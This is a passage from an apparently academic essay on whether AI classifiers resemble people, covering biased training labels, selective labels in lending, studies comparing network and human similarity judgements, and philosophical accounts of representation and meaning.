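For a stop sign, the label is nearly the same as what the designers care about. The two often differ in forecasts about people, because the designers must choose a label they can record.

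In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers wanted to know who would be most ill, but they trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, which insurance records show. It predicted costs well, but Black patients in the data had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to treatment. As a result, at the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

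The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Both models could be called "health risk" models, although they sort patients differently.

Forecasts of reoffending have a similar difficulty. Three of the four datasets that Lin and colleagues used recorded rearrests, and the fourth recorded returns to prison. An arrest depends on the police as well as the person, so a model trained on arrests will partly learn where and whom the police arrest.

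Liu's models show the effect in lending. All of them received the same coded facts about borrowers, but the models trained on officers' decisions relied on far fewer of those facts than the model trained on repayment. SmartCredit resembles the models trained on officers' decisions. If its training worked, a score of 550 is close to what an old-fashioned assessor would have given Lucie, so SmartCredit suits Dever and Cappelen's argument better than a program trained on repayment would. But the image classifiers trained on online workers' labels did not pick up the workers' mistakes, so SmartCredit might agree with assessors on most files and still make its mistakes on quite different files than they do.

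### The loans that nobody made

Another problem for a bank that wants to train a model on repayment is that it has no outcomes for the people it refused, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 salaried applicants and 1,000 self-employed ones. The loan officer approves everyone with a salary, but interviews the self-employed and approves only the half who can explain their business convincingly.

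| Applicants | Number | Would default if given a loan | Approved | Defaults on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Self-employed, convincing | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Self-employed, unconvincing | 500 | 250 (50%) | 0 | none |

Thirty per cent of the self-employed applicants would default, compared with 12 per cent of the salaried ones, but the bank's records show rates of 10 per cent and 12 per cent. A model trained on those records, with data on how applicants earn their living but not on how their interviews went, will predict that the self-employed are slightly safer. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to all 1,000 self-employed applicants, it will expect 100 defaults and get 300.

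Testing the model on loans kept out of training would not reveal the mistake, because the officer chose those borrowers too. The bank could find out only by lending to some of the unconvincing applicants and accepting the losses. Courts have a similar problem, because jailed defendants have little opportunity to be arrested again.

The records that Chen and colleagues used have the same gap. They cover only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the lender from keeping information about applicants it refused. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison, because both the officer and the AI system would have refused the missing applicants. A model trained only on such records would still learn nothing about those applicants.

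SmartCredit avoids this problem because assessors score the people they reject as well as the people they accept, but its scores are at best as well founded as the assessors' opinions. The designers of a credit model must choose between labels based on what borrowers did, which are missing for many applicants, and labels based on someone's opinion, which are available for everyone.

### An ability or a practice?

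The history of the lender that Chen and colleagues studied helps to separate the practice of lending from the abilities behind it, because the practice continued while the abilities changed twice. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers assessed applicants themselves. An AI system then assessed them alone until mid-2023, and since then officers have made the decisions after seeing its recommendations. Throughout, the company kept choosing whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate.

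People and credit models mainly share this practice of sorting applicants for a purpose. Lenders decide what counts as a default (at this company, a payment more than ten days late) and how much risk they will accept, and the model sorts people into the resulting categories. People and models also share some ability, since both can draw a modest amount of information from a short record. But while almost anyone can recognize a stop sign at a glance, people have to infer risk, and they do it badly when the outcome is rare and nobody tells them how their earlier forecasts turned out.

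Dever and Cappelen could reply that a shared practice is enough, since they are looking for a role for the output and the bank gives it one by using the score. But a bank could use numbers drawn from a hat in the same way, so that role would not depend on any ability the program shares with people.

Lucie can learn from the practice what her 550 is for, and the practice may be part of what gives the number its meaning. But it gives her almost no help with her third question, whether the late payments or the French film counted against her. To answer that, she would have to know how the program weighs such things, and a loan officer's reasons would be a poor guide, especially if the program had learned from repayment data.

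## Are the internal representations of networks and people alike?

An AI system and a person can agree about a loan applicant, a road sign or a tumour but weigh the evidence differently. A system's answers, its mistakes and the cues it uses reveal only part of how it tells things apart. Researchers can also examine a network's internal representations to see whether they are organized like people's.

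Their results are relevant to the third step of Dever and Cappelen's argument, that AI systems discriminate by means of a neural net and people have neural nets too. In both, many simple units pass signals to one another, and learning changes how strongly one unit affects the next. The designers of convolutional networks took some inspiration from cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. But the similarity is limited, and Cappelen and Dever themselves wrote in 2021 that neural network programs are "a little like us, but only a little".

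*MAME*, a paper that uses metamers to compare people with networks, reports that networks match people better in the later stages of vision than in the early ones. If the borrowed design made networks resemble people, the early stages should match best, because the designers borrowed from those. One likely reason for the weaker early match is that the first filters of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, cover only 7 by 7 pixels and miss coarse patterns of light and dark.

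### How to compare a network with a person

When a network processes a photograph, every unit in a layer produces a number. Engineers call the list of these numbers the network's representation of the photograph, whether or not it is about anything in the philosophers' sense. Nobody can get such a list from a person, and units rarely correspond even between two networks. Researchers therefore compare which things each system treats as similar, and they call the degree of match representational alignment.

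The simplest test uses three pictures. A person picks the odd one out, and the other two count as the most similar pair. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, and a program calculates how similar each pair of lists is, usually from the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. In this invented example, system A groups pictures by what the things in them are for, and system B groups them by colour.

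| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign and blue parking sign | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Stop sign and red balloon | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Blue parking sign and red balloon | 0.3 | 0.3 |

System A leaves out the balloon, and system B leaves out the parking sign.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole table of similarities between images, including each image's similarity to itself, which is 1 here. From every entry, a program subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds the average of the whole table. If A and B are the resulting tables for the two systems, and A_ij is the entry for images i and j, then

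CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / (√Σ A_ij² × √Σ B_ij²)

The numerator is large when both tables have high entries in the same places. Dividing by the overall size of the two tables makes CKA equal 1 when the tables match except for scale. The two systems above have a CKA of 0.58, although the odd one out is different in each.

A third measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, depends only on which images are closest to a given image. Suppose a driver finds a stop sign most similar to a no-entry sign, a give-way sign and a speed-limit sign. For a detector, the three images nearest to the stop sign are the no-entry sign, the give-way sign and a red balloon. They share two of the three neighbours, so the overlap is 2/3. Researchers repeat this for every image and average the results. Two unrelated systems would score k / (n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of images. With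 ten neighbours and 1,024 images, that is about 0.01.

### Larger networks and human judgements

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave the odd-one-out task to a wide range of networks. The pictures came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, for which 5,301 online workers had made 1.46 million choices. People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out, for example with a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even the best possible predictor would match their choices only about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

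Making ImageNet networks larger improved their classification of photographs but did not consistently bring their choices closer to people's. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people was only 0.1. A network's design had almost no effect on this agreement, while its training data and the goal of its training mattered much more. Networks trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people better. Networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet, although EcoSet was intended to produce a closer match with human perception.

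This further weakens the third step. Two neural nets, even with the same design, can differ greatly in how closely the similarities among their representations match those among ours.

A linear transformation, which replaces a network's list of numbers with weighted sums of those numbers, did improve the match. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned the weights from human choices about some of the objects and tested them on others. Agreement with human choices rose substantially, reaching 60 to 61.5 per cent for the best networks. Agreement also rose on two other sets of pictures, which people had arranged on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The best networks captured food and animals well, but were worse at concepts such as sport and royalty.

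Such a transformation uses only the numbers that the network has already produced, so it cannot add information about a picture. The networks must therefore have already contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently. The faintly altered photographs suggested something similar. With enough human judgements, researchers can partly correct for this difference in weighting.

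### Training networks to agree with people

Asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. The THINGS dataset contains millions of human choices that could correct this, but they cover only a few thousand images. A large network trained directly on them would memorise those images and lose some of its other skills.

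AligNet, a method developed at Google DeepMind, gets around this problem by first fitting a small transformation to a large network so that it imitates human choices on THINGS. This "teacher" network's choices matched people's 61.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then use the teacher to generate millions of choices for a million other images, and retrain other networks on those choices.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested the retrained networks on new choices that 473 people made about trios of images. Some trios showed broadly different things, some showed things from a single category, and others tested the boundaries between categories.

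| Kind of trio | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The retrained networks outscored people on two of the three kinds, but this does not make them more humanlike than people, because a network can outscore individuals by predicting the typical answer. A network's score is how often it matches the majority, while the figure for people is how often one person matches the majority of the others. Suppose that four people leave out the starfish and a fifth leaves out the cat. A network that leaves out the starfish scores 100 per cent, while the people score 80 per cent because the fifth person disagrees with the rest.

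Agreement that comes from training on human-like judgements is also weak evidence for Dever and Cappelen's argument, which starts from systems that people built to classify things. Many of these networks were already good at recognising objects before the retraining, yet one accurate image classifier agreed with people about broadly different things only 36 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. A network can evidently be good at a human task without sharing people's sense of what resembles what. The high scores after retraining do not show whether a network reaches its choices as a person would, because the training rewarded only matching the teacher's judgements.

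The retrained networks learned more than a set of answers, however. The test used pictures and people that were new to them. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. For trios of broadly different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to choose rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although nobody had trained the networks on response times. The networks also got better at learning categories from one example each in 32 of 40 comparisons, and their accuracy on a set of natural photographs that tend to fool networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

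Closer agreement with people about similarity went with better performance here, whereas in the studies of error consistency, greater accuracy tended to make a network's mistakes less like people's. The way people arrange things by similarity seems to be useful for recognising them, and a network can learn it. This is encouraging for building AI systems that people can understand, but we can infer little from it about a stop-sign detector that never had such training.

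Newer general-purpose models do not necessarily acquire this arrangement on their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks had before they were retrained. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, did poorly on Athreya and Malladi's test with three objects.

There may also be no single human arrangement for a network to learn. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and that similarity judgements may vary between people and cultures. Someone sorting photographs for a driving course would group the stop sign with the parking sign, while someone choosing decorations for a red-themed party might group it with the balloon.

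### The same choice for different reasons

A network and a person can pick the same odd one out but rely on different properties. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both will pick the cake. The person may pick it because the other two are animals, while the network may pick it because the other two have similar textures.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for such differences between people and VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014. They used 4.7 million human choices about the THINGS objects and 20 million choices derived from the network's activity. They then used a statistical method to find a small number of properties, or dimensions, that would account for each set of choices. A dimension might be roundness or a connection with food. They found 68 dimensions for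 people and 70 for the network.

Two raters who did not know whether each dimension came from people or the network judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning they concerned what a thing is or what people know about it. More of the network's dimensions concerned how things look, or mixed the two. The overall human and network similarity tables still had a moderate correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80.

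Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. One human dimension consistently picked out animals. Its counterpart in the network gave some animals very low scores but high scores to cages and wire mesh, perhaps because animals often appear behind them in photographs. Another human dimension picked out string-like things, but the network's version also included other things, possibly because they were thin and curved.

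Mahner and colleagues then removed the dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people chose the same picture, but different dimensions mattered most to their choices. Like the two simple stop-sign detectors, they might therefore disagree about an unusual case, such as an empty cage.

CLIP, a newer network than VGG-16, also relied more on appearance than people did, though less than VGG-16. The human results may partly reflect the task. Mahner and colleagues point out that people might rely mainly on appearance when they recognise an object, even if they think about its meaning when they judge similarity. The dimensions are also summaries of choices, and nobody has found 68 corresponding parts in the brain.

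### Do all capable networks become alike?

Networks and people might develop similar internal representations because they learn about the same world, whatever they are made of. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different neural networks are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of an ideal reality.

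A photograph of a street and a written description of it both depend on the same street. A network that learns only from pictures and another that learns only from text might therefore represent things in similar ways if both become good enough. Greater ability might also narrow the range of possible representations, since fewer of them work for many tasks than for a few.

To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. But Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, another measure of alignment.

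Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give two reasons why larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Larger networks often have more units in each layer, so they produce longer lists of numbers. When these lists are long compared with the number of images, CKA is high even for unrelated networks. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

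Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one network's images, so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and calculating the best score again. They repeat this many times and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling normally produces. In the earlier example with three pictures, shuffling gives an average CKA of 0.72, so the score of 0.58 is not evidence of agreement.

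After this correction, the growing similarity in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. Vision and language models still shared more neighbours than expected by chance, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

The size of the image collection also affects how similar two models appear. In a set of 1,024 images, an image may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 in that set to 0.008 among 15 million images. In a large collection, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose,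 while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car.

The overlap between two vision models held up much better. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare the models to animals whose senses give them different but overlapping worlds, and cite Wittgenstein's remark about the lion, which Dever and Cappelen also discuss.

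Later papers dispute how much the models share. You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that Gröger and colleagues had confused whether a measure is local or global with whether it depends on distances. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore tried a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the images in each model by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap generally grew with the models' size, even after the correction. When they also required the distances to match, agreement weakened at both the local and the global scale.

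In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the new measure adds little, because about 88 per cent of the shared links join an image to its nearest neighbour. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question. They say at least part of the drop to 0.008 comes from counting only ten neighbours in a much larger collection, which makes the test stricter.

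The captions used in the comparison also affect the measured alignment. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models, including newer ones. The correlation between a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and its alignment with a vision model was 0.46 with short, untidy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Skill at mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with alignment, so not every kind of capability goes with closer alignment.

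Bangachev and colleagues suggest why different models might place the same things near each other but at different distances. Two models may represent the same attributes of a thing, such as being red and being a road sign, but give these attributes different weights. Things that share many attributes will be close together in both models, but the exact distances will differ. This explanation fits the finding that reweighting the numbers in a network's representations brings its similarities closer to people's.

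*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues describe networks as converging on a probability distribution over events in the world, and that such a distribution is not itself a representation. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar structure would not be enough to determine what a representation is about.

### From agreement among networks to agreement with people

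Networks could come to resemble one another without resembling people, just as the convolutional networks of 2020 shared mistakes mainly with one another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention similarity to the brain only briefly, as additional support. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) treats that similarity as a further prediction that researchers have to test against recordings of brain activity.

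Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People could make little sense of the dimensions that recurred least, and labelled 78 per cent of them as neither visual nor semantic. The most widely shared dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object, at least in part, and people gave only 4 per cent of them that label.

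Models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Networks therefore tend to share the same features with people and other primates as they do with one another.

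But the models don't have much in common with people. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of human choices on average, and the other half predicted 37 per cent. Guessing would predict 33 per cent, and disagreement among people limits even a perfect predictor to about 67 per cent. The less widely shared dimensions mattered as much as the others to how a model arranged the images. Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete".

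Neither a model's size nor its general design reliably affected how much its representations shared with those of other models. Similar designs also don't guarantee a stage-by-stage match with people. *MAME* found a poor match in early vision, and *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the layer most like people is the last one in convolutional networks but a middle one in vision transformers trained on images and text. Some of the similarity is real, but it seems to come more from learning about the same objects than from having a neural network.

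People also influence networks' representations through labels and captions. In the tests of AligNet, the networks agreed with people most about category boundaries, even before retraining, and those that did best on these had learned from human labels or from images paired with text. The networks agreed with people much less about how broad categories relate. A stop-sign detector could therefore learn from its labels to group stop signs together, as people do, but still treat a red balloon as more similar to a stop sign than a parking sign is.

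## When does telling things apart count as representing them?

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns the heating on. The thermostat can tell cold rooms from warm ones, so it has a discriminatory capacity, but it isn't clear that the bent strip is about the temperature or could be inaccurate. Dever and Cappelen need more than a discriminatory capacity because they hope to work out what the outputs of AI systems mean, which is possible only if those outputs represent something.

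Dever and Cappelen imagine someone called Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Alex admits that rocks have no beliefs or conventions, but insists that in rocks a cluster of quartz crystals gives rise to content instead. Dever and Cappelen reply that Alex still has to explain why crystals should give rise to content at all. A thermostat is a better candidate for representing something than the rock, because its metal strip at least changes with the temperature. Philosophers disagree about what else a thermostat would need to represent the temperature.

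### A parrot that says "That's red"

The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. He points out that iron rusts in damp places and not in dry ones, yet has no concept of dampness. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he also discusses a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person. But a person who calls a ball red will also accept that it is coloured, deny that it is green, and reconsider on learning that a red lamp was shining on it. The parrot does none of this. In Brandom's view, a report gets its content from links like these, which let people treat one claim as a reason for or against another, so the parrot's words don't mean that anything is red.

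A stop-sign detector is much like the parrot. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher one for "stop sign" means a lower one for "no stop sign", which slightly resembles one claim ruling out another. But nothing in the network connects "stop sign" with "road sign" or "drivers must stop here". A general AI model that takes in both pictures and text, by contrast, can report a stop sign in a photograph, explain what a driver should do, and withdraw the report if someone points out that the sign is a film prop. Brandom also expects speakers to take responsibility for their claims and to hold one another to them, and it is much less clear that a model does that.

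Perception may need less than language does. The parrot presumably sees the red thing, even if its words mean nothing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. The experience is inaccurate, so it has content, even though the person's reasoning doesn't affect it. Babies and many animals also see things, though they can't give reasons for anything.

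If inference doesn't separate perception from a thermostat's response, constancy might, as Tyler Burge proposes in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Constancy is the ability to perceive a thing's size, shape or colour as the same while the light reaching the eye changes. A thermostat lacks any such ability, so a candle under its metal strip will turn off the heating in a freezing room. A stop-sign detector does better, because it gives the same answer for a near sign and a distant one, or at noon and at dusk, even though the pixels differ greatly. It therefore has a stronger claim to perceptual content than to a concept of stop signs. This fits Dever and Cappelen's description of such systems' capacities as "perceptual", though they put the word in quotation marks.

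### How a state can be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses these examples to introduce a long tradition of explaining representation by information. On Fred Dretske's influential notion of information, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Information of this kind can't be false, which makes it hard to use to explain representation, because a representation must be able to be inaccurate.

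Replacing information with mere correlation doesn't solve the problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes an objection by Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain brain state, but a horse causes it in poor light. We would like to say that the state then misrepresents the horse as a dog. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if it represents that, it doesn't misrepresent the horse.

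Dretske answered that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so its reading is wrong whenever the tank isn't full. Ruth Millikan traces functions to natural selection and emphasises how the rest of the organism uses a state. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the general idea with cats that could represent birds, and so ate better and left more offspring than cats that could not. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution.

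Dretske had already described how learning might do this in animals, and training a network works in a similar way. Suppose a stop-sign network's random starting weights make one unit slightly more active when a picture contains an octagon. When this unit is active, "stop sign" is usually the correct answer. The training program therefore uses the gradient to strengthen the unit's connection to the "stop sign" score, which reduces the error. It also adjusts the connections leading into the unit, so that the unit responds to octagons more reliably. After thousands of adjustments, the unit strongly influences the output because its activity coincided with octagons. On Dretske's account, this history could give the unit the function of indicating octagons.

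A thermostat's strip has a function too, but only because engineers gave it one. Dretske thought that instruments get their functions from people, whereas animals that learn acquire their own. A trained network falls in between, because its own successes and failures shaped its weights, but people chose the labels that determined what counted as success.

If functions depend on history, an exact copy without that history has no functions. Suppose a computer chose a network's weights at random and happened to match those of a trained stop-sign detector. The two networks would give the same answer to every photograph, but on this view only the trained one would represent anything. Cappelen and Dever call the similar result for Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a person, arguably bad. The result is easier to accept for a detector, because it's hard to say what mistake the accidental network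 would be making if it failed to respond to a stop sign.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different objection. Functional accounts explain what a state represents within a system already organised to use content, but they can't explain how a system comes to be organised that way. The engineers and the driver who use a detector's light already have contents of their own, so a functional account can explain what the light represents for them more easily than it can show that the network represents anything by itself.

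### What a trained wasp does

Cappelen and Dever use functions to explain predication, the act of attributing a property to something. A system could refer to Lucie, the mortgage applicant, and to the property of being high-risk, and even list the two together, without claiming that Lucie is high-risk.

They start from the philosopher Peter Hanks, who thinks that predicating a property is sorting things into groups. People can predicate greenness of an object by putting it with other green things, by grouping it with them in thought, or by saying that it is green. Hanks applies this to sniffer wasps, which people can train to find landmines. He says that a wasp that flies to an object predicates of it the property of smelling like TNT. Hanks thus credits the wasp with what Brandom denies the parrot, although both animals have simply learned to respond to something. On his view, telling things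 apart is nearly enough for representing them, so a classifier would easily count as representing things.

Cappelen and Dever narrow this very generous account by adding that an act is predication only if its function is to give rise to judgements that guide action. The wasp meets this condition in a simple way, because its trainers laced the TNT with sugar, and the wasp tries to extract the sugar after flying to it. An AI system's function could come from its designers' intentions, from whatever corresponds to survival for the system, or from the goals of the people and the system together, and Cappelen and Dever don't choose between these. The designers' intentions are the most natural source for a credit scorer. If the scorer's function came from its own survival, it would depend on whatever made banks keep using the program, which might not be accuracy about borrowers.

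Another philosopher, Scott Soames, separates predication from commitment, because a person can imagine a ball as red without believing that it is. The distinction matters little for a stop-sign detector, which can't pretend or suppose. But a general model can describe a street in a short story and then describe a real street in a photograph, so anyone explaining its outputs has to say what makes only the second description a claim about the world.

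### Testing one unit

Researchers can test these accounts by recording and changing the activity inside a network. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a test for networks that process language, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it more widely. Under this test, a state represents a property in a given task only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

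In an invented stop-sign network, one unit seems to respond to octagons and another to red. Each unit is either off (0) or on (1). The score for "stop sign" is three times the octagon unit's value plus twice the red unit's value, and the score for "no stop sign" is always 3.5.

To test for information, an experimenter could show the network 1,000 pictures, half of them with an octagon. Suppose that the octagon unit turns on for 450 of the 500 octagons and for 50 of the other pictures. Learning that the unit is on would then raise the probability of an octagon from 50 to 90 per cent. The pictures should include octagonal mirrors and round red signs, in case the unit is responding to the colour or the word STOP instead. When the information is spread over many units, researchers often train a second, smaller classifier, called a probe, to read it from the units' activity.

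Probing alone can't show that the network uses the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point and distinguishes forming a representation from using it. To test for use, the experimenter has to change the unit's activity and leave everything else the same. Geiger and his co-authors describe a method called an interchange intervention, which gives part of a network the value it would have had for a different input.

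| Picture | Octagon unit | Red unit | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Stop sign, with the octagon unit switched off | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Round red sign | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Round red sign, with the octagon unit switched on | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

When the experimenter switches the unit on or off, the network's answers change even though the pictures stay the same, so the network uses the unit. If the answers had stayed the same, the unit would have carried information about octagons without affecting the network's decision.

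To look for misrepresentation, the experimenter could search for pictures without an octagon that turn the unit on. Suppose a round red sign behind a fence does this, because the bars make its edge look straight in places. The network then gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.82, and switching the unit off lowers this to 0.18. It is natural to say that the unit misrepresented the sign as an octagon and that this caused the wrong answer.

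This is Fodor's problem again, because the unit might correctly represent "an octagon, or a round sign behind a fence". Geiger and colleagues recognise that if a description is built to fit all of a network's behaviour, none of that behaviour counts as an error. They suggest two reasons to prefer a description that fits less than perfectly. It may be simpler and predict new cases better, or the larger system may treat the misfire as an error and tend to correct it. An experimenter could test the second reason by training the network further on labelled pictures of round signs behind fences. If the unit stops responding to them but still responds to octagons, that supports calling the earlier response an error. After training, a detector has no such tendency of its own and depends on its engineers to correct it.

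Some philosophers would drop the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the condition redundant for its own purposes. Without this condition, though, it would be hard to use the test to distinguish the octagon unit from smoke, which carries information that people use to find fires.

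Real networks rarely have a single unit for a property. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The right answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. The network seemed to work out whether the first pair matched, do the same for the second, and compare the results. Researchers found each of these steps in a combination of units rather than in particular units, and only after mathematically rotating the space of the units' activity. The same kinds of test can be used on general models, but only by researchers with access to their internal activity.

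### What a concept adds

Even if the octagon unit passes all three tests, the network may have no concept of an octagon. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as a part of thought that people can combine freely with others and that gives access to stored information. He asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most people have never thought of one, but they can combine the concepts at once and then use what they know about crabs and skiing to picture what the crab does with its claws.

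Gareth Evans expressed the first part of this as the generality constraint. Someone who can think that the sign is red and that the van is blue must also be able to think that the sign is blue and that the van is red. According to Elisabeth Camp, a creature meets this constraint weakly if it would represent a new combination, such as a blue sign, when it saw one. To meet it strongly, the creature must also be able to form new combinations without the matching stimulus. The invented network has separate units for shape and colour, so it might register a blue octagon the first time someone showed it one. It couldn't represent one otherwise, so it couldn't consider whether a blue stop sign would confuse drivers.

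General models combine words freely and can discuss blue stop signs without seeing any. But a concept in Shea's sense must also connect with perception, action and feeling. Fisher points out in *Distinctively Human* that someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there and imagine the sound of the bees. Fisher concludes that language models lack concepts, mainly because they can't see, smell or pick lavender. That argument needs revising for models that can take in photographs but still can't smell.

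A model that accepts photographs may still be unable to use visual information when it reasons. To test this, researchers could find the internal state that a picture of an octagon produces, insert it while the model reads a text about an unspecified shape, and see whether the model reasons as if the shape has eight sides.

People can share a concept without having all the relevant experience or knowledge. In an example by Tyler Burge, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, but his belief is still about arthritis because he belongs to a language community whose doctors know what the word means. If this is correct, a chatbot that has never had a headache might still share our concept of one. It would have to use language as we do and have a task that concerns headaches, such as diagnosing a patient, rather than just predicting the next word.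 A stop-sign detector can't get a concept this way because it doesn't use language.

### Does meaning need intentions?

An AI system may use our words without meaning anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her claim was false, although the sentence would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. Her intention seems to settle which meaning counts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else.

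Their argument is about language models and has less force against a stop-sign detector. A traffic light has no intentions, but red still means "stop" because people gave it that meaning. Engineers can give a detector's blinking light a meaning in the same way. However, if the engineers' intentions were all that mattered, a light that blinked at random would mean "stop sign" just as well, and the detector's ability to tell signs apart would contribute nothing to the light's meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine a perverse programmer who makes a program for examining moles print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of a verdict on the mole. It would be odd to conclude that the program had become very bad legal software. Its training seems to help make it a medical program, whatever message it prints.

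The argument is really aimed at general models, but some of its support is out of date. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that language models learn only from text and so have no information about the things that words refer to. But a model that also learns from pictures has some information about how the two kinds of bat look. They also argue that the way these models are trained and process information doesn't give them intentions. Cappelen and Dever, who now regard ChatGPT as a complete cognitive agent, would reject this too.

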